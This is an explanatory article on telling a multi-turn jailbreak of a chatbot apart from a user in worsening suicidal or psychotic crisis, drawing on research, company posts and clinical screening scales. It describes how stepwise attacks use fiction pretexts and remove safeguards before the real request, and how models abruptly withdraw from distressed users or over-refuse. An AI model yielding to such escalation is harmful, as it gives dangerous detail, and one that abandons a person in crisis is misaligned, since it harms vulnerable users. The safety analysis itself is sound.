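# Telling an attack on a chatbot apart from a user in worsening mental crisis

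## Two explanations for a conversation that grows darker

Millions of people hold long conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a small share of those conversations grow darker. One explanation is an attack, also called adversarial escalation, in which the user deliberately steers the conversation step by step towards output that the model should withhold. The other is deterioration, a worsening of the user's mental state, such as growing suicidal thinking, mania or delusion. Deterioration can end in a crisis, in which the user may soon suffer or cause serious harm. Security engineers mostly deal with attacks, and clinicians with deterioration. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) remark in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that the technical and clinical communities often speak different languages. Chatbot developers need both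 kinds of expertise because an attacker and a user whose mental state is worsening can write the same words.

In an invented conversation, a user asks a chatbot late one evening for help with a short story about a man who has stopped answering his phone. The model drafts an opening. In the second message, the user asks what the man thinks about at night, and in the third complains that the answer is too hopeful because people in that state do not think about hope. In the fourth, the user mentions in passing having barely slept and having done nothing all week except work on the story. The model expresses some concern and adds a helpline number. In the fifth, the user asks it to leave the helpline out because it ruins the scene. In the sixth, the user asks how the man would end his life, in enough detail for a reader to believe it.

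If this is an attack, the user is using the story as a pretext, complaining about hope to make the tone darker, mentioning sleep to gain sympathy, and using the fifth message to remove a safeguard before making the real request. If it is deterioration, the man in the story is the user, who finds it easier to write about him than to say "I". The six messages are also consistent with a tired writer on a deadline.

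Reading the messages one at a time does not help much. The first two are unremarkable. The fourth seems the strongest evidence of distress, but an attacker could easily type it. The fifth seems to point most strongly to an attack, yet Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people who have lived through suicidal crises avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold. The sixth is a disguised request, meaning a request for dangerous detail presented as fiction, research or concern for someone else, and people in danger make those too. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) states that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. Most of the information is in the trajectory, the course of the conversation over its turns (a turn is one user message and the model's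 reply), but in the invented case even the trajectory fits both explanations.

### Small steps, planned and unplanned

A language model writes each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A multi-turn attack exploits this by making each request go only a little further than the last, so that the earlier text makes the next step look like more of the same work. The model would very likely refuse the sixth message about the man and his phone if it came first, but after five messages of storytelling, it looks like a request for the next scene.

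*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a well-known attack in which no single turn looks unsafe and the harmful content appears only after enough shared context has built up. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) write in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* that moderation can miss unsafe intent spread across a dialogue if it checks one turn at a time. (A "jailbreak" gets a model past its restrictions.) One research dataset holds 537 multi-turn attacks written by humans, which exploit the coherence of a conversation in ways that automated single-message attacks do not.

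A user's mental state also deteriorates in small steps, but nobody plans them. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint from King's College London, describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Much of that drift may never produce an alarming sentence. Users may chat compulsively, lose sleep, withdraw from other people and focus more and more on the chatbot. The model's own replies can add to the drift, because a reply that validates a shaky belief becomes part of the context for the next one. In the multi-turn studies that Morrin cites, warmth and talk of a "relationship" usually appear after the second turn and then snowball. Accumulated context therefore contributes both to an attacker's success and to a vulnerable user's decline.

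Saltz and Leibowicz describe a spectrum that starts with self-harm to relieve emotional pain, without any wish to die, and continues through passive thoughts of death to active suicidal thinking, planning, intent, preparation and attempt. People move along it in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation, so a lighter stretch doesn't prove that the danger has passed. Signals can be explicit, such as a statement of wanting to die, or implicit, such as a remark about being a burden or feeling cut off from everyone.

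Morrin also cautions that two users can write similar things in very different mental states, which matters for any method that works from text alone. Some of the highest-risk patients say very little, and some whose speech no longer reflects reality pose no danger to themselves or anyone else.

### Why length matters

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI published the post four months after Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California who had talked with ChatGPT for months, died by suicide.

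The weakness was neither new nor confined to one company. Morrin notes that Microsoft capped the length of Bing chatbot sessions in 2023, after finding that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone. Morrin also cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models did worse over several turns than in one. Saltz and Leibowicz discuss the weakening of safeguards and the slow, deliberate wearing down of a model under a single heading. That grouping seems right as a description of the model's failure, but it doesn't show what the user was doing, since an attacker prolongs a conversation on purpose and a person in despair may have nobody else to talk to.

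OpenAI has reported on the problem several times since. About a week after the August post, its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new set of long test conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. The company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in these conversations. In the accompanying graph of a 40-turn test, as Morrin describes it, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version held steadier. The following month, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.1 explained that the company's pre-release tests typically use very long conversations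 seeded with bad replies from past models, which makes them demanding because the model has to recover from a context that has already gone wrong.

The May 2026 post reports further gains. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Where the risk only became clear across separate conversations, the gains on the then default model were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. These gains came partly from "safety summaries", short notes that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation to the next. The numbers are encouraging but hard to interpret, because they come from OpenAI's own tests and the post gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

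Outsiders have checked some of the company's other protections. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reported on more than 4,000 test prompts. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parental alert arrived. OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, according to a Reuters story carried in Chinese by 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the tests, answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations triggered a notice. These results concern alerts, so they don't contradict the 95% figure for the model's replies, but they suggest some caution about safety claims that nobody outside the company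 has tried to reproduce.

Fewer than 2% of teenage users had chatted for more than three hours without a break, according to 凤凰网's account of OpenAI's first report on teenage use. But session length is a poor guide to deterioration that builds up over weeks of short visits.

### How common each one is

The best-known figures on deterioration come from OpenAI's October 2025 post. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress in text and used them to estimate how often those signs appear in real ChatGPT conversations. In a given week, around 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied these shares to about 800 million weekly users,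 which gives 1.2 million in the first group and 560,000 in the second.

The shares are smaller when counted by message. Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking or intent appeared in 0.05% of messages, and signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01%. One user can appear in more than one category. All of these figures are counts of signs in text, not diagnoses, and OpenAI called them initial estimates that might change materially as its methods improved. Its May 2026 post gave no new shares and described such cases only as uncommon.

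There is no comparable figure for attacks. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. About 28% said they had ever tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused. Their motives were split about evenly between entertainment, curiosity about the system's limits and a wish for specific information. The survey measured how many people had ever tried, so it can't be used to calculate a share of conversations. Its definition of an attempt would also include a person in distress who rewords a question after a refusal.

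Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, labelled about 5% of 2.2 million conversations in public datasets as jailbreak attempts, successful or not. The label depends on an automatic toxicity score for the user's text, regardless of intent, so it would miss a courteous attack made in small steps and count a merely abusive user as an attacker. The data also include sessions from hacker conferences where participants were trying to break the model. The 5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often stepwise attacks happen. The study's main finding is that the labelled attempts looked almost the same as ordinary chats on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability, which suggests that a detector cannot rely on elaborate language to identify attackers.

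### What a classifier's numbers mean

A classifier is a model that gives each case a score and flags the cases above some threshold. A trajectory-level classifier scores the conversation so far, while simpler ones score only the latest message. The table shows a hypothetical classifier applied to one million users in a week. It assumes that 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning or intent, based on OpenAI's estimate.

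| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Users with signs of suicidal planning or intent | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| All other users | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of real cases among all cases, here 1,500 in a million. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, here 1,350 out of 1,500, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 9,985 out of 998,500, or 1%. Even with these rates, only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users are real cases. This share, about one in eight, is the classifier's precision. OpenAI compares this to medical testing in a footnote, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

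A higher threshold would cut false alarms but miss more real cases. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random real case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC can't be calculated from the table, which uses only one threshold. It also ignores the base rate, so a classifier with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when real cases are rare.

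The same arithmetic applies to the prevalence estimates. A measuring system with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 0.1% of users for signs of suicidal planning even if no users showed any, and OpenAI's estimate is only 0.15%. The company warned that small differences in measurement can change its numbers considerably, but its post doesn't include the system's recall or false positive rate.

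In the table, a real case is a user whose text shows certain signs. Predicting which users will die by suicide is a different task, because few people do, even in a group considered high-risk. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who put the number at three or four in every hundred high-risk people over the next couple of years.

Without a base rate for attacks, a detector's precision could be almost anything. Suppose a detector has the same 90% recall and 1% false positive rate. If 5% of conversations were attacks, about 83% of its flags would be correct. If 0.1% were attacks, only about 8% would be correct, and some of the false flags could fall on people in distress.

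## What each case calls for, and where the right responses coincide

A chatbot can refuse by withholding dangerous detail while continuing the conversation, or by withdrawing from the user, which includes refusing the subject, turning cold or ending the conversation. A bare "I can't help with that" withholds the detail and also withdraws from the user. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to suicidal thoughts, also separates refusing harmful assistance from refusing to engage with someone who wants help, because people who mention self-harm are typically expressing distress.

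| Choice | If the user is an attacker | If the user is in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Give the dangerous detail? | No, because the user may misuse it or pass it on | No, because the user may act on it |
| Keep engaging with the person? | Optional: the model may turn brief, refuse the subject or end the conversation | Yes: the model should keep talking, ask about the danger and point to human help |

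A model should withhold harmful content in both cases but withdraw from the conversation only when it is under attack. If it withholds the content and keeps talking, it therefore treats a person in crisis correctly even without knowing which kind of user is writing. If the user is an attacker, the model will have been polite unnecessarily and the attacker will get a few more attempts.

Anthropic's instructions to Claude follow this pattern for self-harm. A system prompt is the standing text that a model receives before each conversation, and Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the September version for one of its main models. If someone mentions distress and asks for information that could be used for self-harm, Claude should withhold the information and address the distress. It may keep a conversational tone while declining. But the same prompt also includes advice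 to give shorter replies whenever a conversation "feels risky or off". That makes sense against an attack, which depends on the model continuing to produce text, but a person in crisis might feel that the model has turned cold after a run of clipped replies.

The two choices fit suicidal users better than users who are losing touch with reality. A manic or deluded user may never ask for dangerous detail, in which case the model should stay with them but withhold its agreement. Anthropic tells Claude to validate such a person's emotions without validating the false beliefs, and to share its concerns openly.

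### The evidence that withdrawal harms

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested whether a model keeps inviting a person to talk as signs of risk accumulate. They took seven risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour from an earlier meta-analysis, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and past self-injury without intent to die. They wrote statements expressing these factors and arranged them in five random sequences, one for each fictional client. In July 2025, 43 US therapists and trainees played the clients, rewording each statement and sending it to OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After each reply, they marked whether it named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the user to seek support, gave a specific resource such as a helpline, and invited further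 discussion of the concern. They marked 829 replies in total.

Only 14% of the replies invited the user to say more, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh.

Other parts of the replies were good. Nearly all of them expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, and the odds that a reply named the risk rose by about 62% every two turns. OLMo stayed sympathetic and did not refuse the subject, but it stopped asking the person to go on. This looks more like a polite handoff than a rejection, but Judd and colleagues still call it withdrawal because someone who has confided in a chatbot may read the change as stigma and become less willing to seek help elsewhere.

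Each turn added one more risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of mounting risk from the effect of a longer conversation. Only one participant marked each reply, and the study tested only five of the 5,040 possible orders. OLMo-2-32b dates from April 2025 and performed about as well as GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, on academic benchmarks, so the exact rates are probably a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. The finding is better treated as a hazard to test for, as Judd and colleagues present it.

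Sources also disagree somewhat about whether a chatbot should invite someone to keep talking. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the June predecessor of the September prompt, told Claude never to ask a person to keep talking to it and to avoid repeating its willingness to continue, in order to prevent over-reliance. A model that obeyed would probably score badly with Judd's clinicians. The published September prompt no longer contains the passage. Both positions seem reasonable for different users. Someone who has just disclosed a past attempt needs to hear that the subject is welcome, while someone who has been chatting compulsively for days, as in the slow declines that Morrin describes, may need encouragement to stop.

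Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about refusals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The interviewed users often described a refusal as a break in a relationship. One said it felt like losing a friend, and another felt shame when the chatbot called a subject inappropriate. One professional expected a person who already felt hopeless to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another thought that giving only a crisis number could feel to a user as if the AI was "hanging up on them".

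Gentler wording did not reliably help. The users distinguished hard refusals, which flatly decline to continue, from soft refusals, which steer towards another topic. One user came to prefer hard refusals because soft ones had started to look like camouflage to her. Stock phrases appeared in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation, and she could no longer tell what was going on.

The survey ratings are milder than the interviews. Participants read refusal scenarios and rated their psychological impact on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. The scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts, which lean towards bad experiences, so one might have expected lower scores. But individual ratings varied widely, and an average near neutral can hide some serious harm. Participants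 also rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the short-term effects (3.49). One user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, was angry and sad at the time but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. Other users distrusted crisis lines or found generic referrals useless.

The professionals generally supported referral, though they recognized that it could feel like abandonment. They considered a chatbot's replies too unpredictable to rely on in a crisis. This is a fair objection to a model trying to act as a therapist, but it isn't a reason for the model to withdraw, since it can urge someone to call a helpline and still answer their next message.

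Tang's sample is small, and only 13 of the 32 users had received a refusal while seeking support. All the participants were volunteers living in the United States. Some of their examples didn't involve a crisis. In one, the chatbot mistook a remark about alcohol and ageing for a request for medical advice. The study gives good reason to believe that withdrawal can hurt, but it can't show how often it does.

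*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological injury caused by a sudden cutoff, which might also raise the risk of physical harm. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that repeating a refusal word for word does not remove the risk. The user either escalates or leaves. Leaving is a success for the developer if the user is an attacker, but it may be the worst possible outcome if the user is suicidal.

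Neither Judd nor Tang measured whether anyone's suicidal thinking, self-harm or use of services changed after a chatbot withdrew. The case for staying in the conversation rests on users' accounts and on suicide-prevention practice, which emphasizes sustained contact. It seems strong enough to act on, mainly because staying has so few downsides once the model has withheld the dangerous detail.

### Does asking about suicide cause it?

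A model that continues the conversation could ask the person whether they are thinking about suicide. Many people fear that asking might give the person the idea. According to the review *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of the research ethics committee members in a 2015 survey worried that suicide research might worsen participants' risk.

The review finds that the data overwhelmingly show the opposite, and that discussing suicide with patients often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts. In one of the studies it cites, 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder said that talking about suicide did not distress them. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* concludes more cautiously, from meta-analyses and reviews, that asking does not appear to induce suicidal thoughts. Judd and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Dazzi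 and colleagues to the same effect. They also cite a meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of prevention research, in which interventions that dealt explicitly with suicidality worked better than those that avoided it.

Asking also brings out information that the user might not volunteer. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support* tested language models that estimate a person's need for support from written answers. The estimates improved significantly when the researchers added an explicit question about suicidality, because people often don't mention suicidal thoughts unless asked.

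In most of this research, the questions came from clinicians and researchers, who can notice a reaction and follow it up. The studies can't rule out a different effect when a chatbot asks at two in the morning, but they give no reason to treat the question itself as dangerous.

Asking the question also does little harm if the model has misread the user. A novelist will say that everything is fine. An attacker may falsely claim to be suicidal, but gains nothing by it if the model withholds the detail whatever the answer. Attackers have an incentive to lie only when a developer makes access to something depend on the answer.

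### When Claude may end a conversation

Ending the conversation is the plainest form of withdrawal. In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models do this in its consumer apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains the feature mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. In testing, Opus 4 had shown "a pattern of apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations when it could.

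Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect it have failed and no productive exchange seems possible, or when the user asks Claude to end it. Even then, Anthropic directs Claude not to end the conversation if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

The exception matches the second row of the table, and it also covers some people who look like attackers. A user who rages at the model and threatens to hurt a relative is abusive and may be asking for dangerous detail, but is also in crisis, in the sense of being about to cause serious harm, so under the rule Claude stays in the conversation. The word "might" sets a low bar, so Claude should also stay in doubtful cases. But Claude still has to notice the risk, which is difficult when someone expresses despair only through insults.

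The ability to end a conversation is a weak defence against attacks, because the user can immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message to branch off from the ended conversation. Editing also preserves the context that a multi-turn attack depends on. A developer therefore loses very little security by leaving a doubtful conversation open.

Anthropic has since changed what it publishes about the rule. The June 2026 prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation after one warning if it was being mistreated. The September prompt doesn't mention this ability and tells Claude to stay steady and helpful with abusive users. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed the omission and asked the new model about it. The model replied that it could still end a chat after several redirections and a clear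 warning, and that these rules came from a separate block of instructions, which is not part of the published prompt.

A model's description of its own instructions is not firm evidence, although this one was quite specific. The exception for users at risk is the rule that most directly separates an abusive user from a person in danger, but it does not appear in either of the two published prompts or in the model's description as Willison quotes it. Anthropic may well have kept the exception in the unpublished block. Unfortunately, outsiders can't confirm that from the published text.

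### Judging the output instead of the user

Some researchers argue that a model should consider what its reply would enable, without trying to work out who is writing or why, because intent isn't visible in text. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 under the name "safe completions".

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a failure of the older method, which trained models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the one with a neutral tone and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. A patient attacker can therefore get around a rule based on apparent intent by phrasing a request carefully.

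The first of two stages in safe-completion training uses examples to teach the model to choose among three kinds of reply. It answers harmless requests directly. For sensitive ones, it gives general guidance without operational detail. When it cannot safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

In the second stage, the model generates replies and receives a reward for each. One grader scores the reply's safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe breach of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

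*r* = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores show the effect. Full dangerous instructions might get *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that leaves out the dangerous part and helps with the rest might get *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, meaning support for the user's underlying wellbeing and goals when the model can't do what the user asked. The formula therefore favours replies that withhold the dangerous part but still help the user.

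Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on two pairs of models. One pair was two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5, gives a less clean comparison because the models also differ in many other respects. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, which an automated grader sorted into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning that the intent was unclear.

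In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies safer on dual-use prompts and left safety about the same on other prompts. Safe replies to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because the model offered cautions and alternatives instead of refusing outright. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

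Remaining failures also became less severe. In a separate test on biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automated graders. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion replies and 87% of the refusal-trained replies as safe. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%.

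OpenAI ran these tests itself, but the controlled comparison is well designed and its results are consistent in direction. The main limitation here is that the 9,000 prompts covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive personal information, but not self-harm. Applying the results to people in crisis therefore means extrapolating from other kinds of risk.

### How far safe completions remove the need to tell the cases apart

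In the invented conversation about the man who has stopped answering his phone, the user asks in the sixth message how the man would end his life. A model trained on safe completions should leave out the method whether the user is an attacker, a person in despair or a writer. It can still write about the man's evening, so a writer would lose little. Giving out dangerous detail is the one mistake a later reply can't undo. Safe completions therefore help a great deal here, because the model can withhold that detail mostly without having to decide whether it faces an attack or a crisis.

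Whether an output is safe can depend on who receives it. An everyday fact may be harmless to almost everyone but dangerous to someone who has just described wanting to die. Anthropic's rule about distressed users who ask for information reflects this. A model that judges the output must therefore still notice when a user is getting worse, but it doesn't have to rule out an attack before withholding information.

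OpenAI's policy on illicit wrongdoing also takes intent into account. Yuan and colleagues write that the model should disengage and politely refuse when a user clearly states a wish to do harm, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed. The rule makes sense there, but applied to someone who clearly states a wish to die, it would make the model withdraw when that person most needs support. The right response to a clear statement of intent therefore depends on whom the user means to harm, and the reward formula can't determine that response unless the graders already know what good support looks like.

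The formula doesn't specify tone. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, recommends a clear "no" but warns that moral criticism may worsen a distressed user's state. It also finds that replies that treat a harmful request as a symptom of a psychological problem can feel like a judgement and provoke the user to argue. Either approach can therefore backfire if the model misjudges whether the user is an attacker or a person in crisis.

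A refusal can state the limit plainly without blaming or diagnosing the user. *PsychoSafe* (2026) takes a similar approach, basing refusals on established principles of psychological intervention. It lists violence as one of five areas where a refusal should include support or de-escalation. Users in Tang's study liked refusals that blamed the system's limits, such as a companion chatbot's apology that it was still learning to talk about a topic. This spares the user's feelings, but it is misleading if the model could answer and is deliberately withholding the answer.

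A warm tone that comforts a despairing user may leave a deluded user's beliefs unchallenged. Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which earlier versions may have told users what they wanted to hear. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 10%. The company attributes the difference to a trade-off between friendliness and pushback. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could sometimes find excessive, and had toned this down in Opus.

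The formula also doesn't settle whether a chatbot should ask directly about suicidal thoughts, though the reward could favour such questions if the graders count them as helpful. Anthropic's September prompt tells Claude to raise concerns openly but doesn't tell it to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, which seems a missed opportunity given the clinical evidence.

Models appear to do worse at these parts than at withholding. In the same post, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but only 86% of the time in longer conversations. In the longer conversations, graders also checked whether the model asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided both over-refusing and over-sharing. The tests differ in other ways too, so these extra criteria may not be what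 lowered the score.

Output rules also can't determine when to end a conversation. A closing message can pass any safety check because it contains nothing dangerous, yet still leave a suicidal person alone. The decision depends on how likely the user is to be in crisis, and on how much harm wrongly ending the conversation would do compared with wrongly continuing it.

The mildest way to bring in another person doesn't require judging the user's intent. When a classifier on Claude.ai detects possible suicidal thinking, or a fictional scenario centred on suicide or self-harm, a banner points the user to helplines and trained staff. An attacker can ignore the banner, and a novelist may find it only mildly annoying.

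It is less obvious how hard to press the referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) ran 150 conversations with each of 17 chatbots. In each conversation, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every recommendation of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbots kept recommending help through an average of 3.0 refusals when the user disclosed passive thoughts of death and 3.3 when the user disclosed active suicidal thinking. When the user later changed the subject, the chatbots recommended help again in 40% of the passive cases and 53% of the active ones.

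The right number isn't clear. A chatbot that gives up early may lose the best chance of getting the user to human help, and one that repeats the same line can produce the dead end that *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* describes. A professional in Tang's study suggested asking the user which of two crisis services they would rather use. This varies the message and gives the user some control.

Stronger steps, such as alerting a relative, notifying the police or banning the account, can do serious harm if the company has misjudged the user. The company can show a banner to everyone whose conversation turns to suicide, including novelists, but it has to judge who is writing before it takes one of these stronger steps.

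## What clinical suicide risk assessment can and cannot contribute

Hospitals face a similar problem every day, because emergency department staff have to judge how much danger a patient is in, and some patients exaggerate to get a bed. Clinicians use standard questions, and scales that turn the answers into a level of risk. The questions are useful to chatbot designers, but the scales are much less useful because they predict suicide badly even when a trained person applies them face to face.

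### What an assessment asks

The best-known set of questions is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration endorsed it in 2011 and 2012. Its short version, the screener, has six questions. Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, studied the screener at Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department, where staff were told to screen every patient. The first five questions covered thoughts in the past month, and the sixth covered behaviour in the past three months. The table combines that study's risk levels with the question order described in *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*.

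| Question | Subject | What a "yes" changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wishing to be dead or never to wake up | Low risk; question 2 follows whatever the answer |
| 2 | Actual thoughts of suicide | Still low risk, but questions 3 to 5 follow; after a "no", the interviewer skips to question 6 |
| 3 | Thinking about how | Moderate risk |
| 4 | Some intention of acting | High risk |
| 5 | A worked-out plan and the intention to carry it out | High risk |
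| 6 | A recent attempt, or steps towards one | High risk, whatever the other answers |

Questions 1 and 2 cover ideation (thoughts of being dead or of suicide), question 3 covers whether the patient has thought about how, question 4 covers intent, and question 5 covers a plan. Suppose a patient has thought about suicide but not about how, and has no intention of acting. She screens as low risk. If she adds that she has started working out the details and intends to go through with it, she moves to high risk, although her diagnosis and history have not changed. If she denies any intention but took steps towards an attempt last month, her answer to question 6 alone puts her at high risk.

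The questions run from mild to severe, but people don't have to progress in that order. *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior* (Bryan, 2023) contrasts models in which people progress by stages with a "multiple pathways" model, in which someone who only wishes to be dead can go straight to suicidal behaviour. If the second model is right, a user whose most severe statement is that they would like not to wake up may still be in serious danger.

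A full assessment covers several things that the screener leaves out, including access to means. Saltz and Leibowicz list such access among the circumstances that make people more likely to act on suicidal thoughts. Clinicians ask about it largely because the patient and family can change it. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* credits counselling on access to means, among other measures, with reducing risk. Without discussing any method, a chatbot can encourage someone to put distance between themselves and whatever they might use.

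Clinicians also ask about attempts from years ago. Saltz and Leibowicz call past behaviour the strongest predictor of suicide, but it can still be a weak one. Bjureberg and colleagues cite research finding that almost 4% of people who self-harm die by suicide within five years.

Protective factors, such as a reason to go on living or a friend who can stay the night, make an attempt less likely in someone who is already at risk. A clinician who learns of such a friend can phone them right away.

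The last subject is recent change. *Seven-Year Outcomes of Patients Evaluated for Suicidality* (Lambert, 2002) lists a recent attempt, hopelessness, intoxication, psychosis and an inability to reassure the clinician among the immediate risk factors. Past attempts, serious mental illness and poor health are long-term risk factors, and emergency staff can do less about them.

In the invented conversation about the man who has stopped answering his phone, the user mentions barely sleeping and doing nothing all week except work on the story, both of which may be recent changes. Everything else in the six messages is about the character, so a model could not fill in the screener for the user without asking them questions.

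### Why hours and days matter

A risk factor is a lasting trait or history linked to suicide, while a warning sign is a recent change that suggests near-term danger. Most of the seven factors that Judd and colleagues built their test around are lasting, such as a past attempt or hospital stay. Clinicians can use lasting factors to judge whom to worry about over the years, but not to explain why a person is in more danger tonight than last night.

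*Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (Kleiman, Turner and colleagues, 2017) measured how quickly suicidal thinking changes. Researchers recruited 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the previous year through Reddit forums on self-harm and related topics. For 28 days, a phone app prompted them at four random times a day, four to eight hours apart, to rate from 0 to 4 how much they wanted to kill themselves at that moment, how strongly they intended to, and how well they could resist the urge. They also rated how hopeless, lonely and burdensome they felt. In a second study, 36 psychiatric inpatients did the same during stays that averaged about ten days. The two groups completed 2,891 and 649 assessments.

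In the first group, 29% of the ratings of suicidal thinking differed from the previous rating by at least a standard deviation, as did 28% among the inpatients. All of the inpatients and 94% of the first group had at least one change that large. Most of the first group were young women who used online forums, which would be a reason for caution, but the inpatients showed nearly the same pattern.

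Hopelessness, loneliness and the feeling of being a burden also changed within hours, although older theories had treated them as fairly stable. They rose and fell with suicidal thoughts but did little to predict the next change in those thoughts. The line between risk factors and warning signs is therefore less firm than the definitions suggest, since someone who has been hopeless for years can still become much more hopeless in an afternoon.

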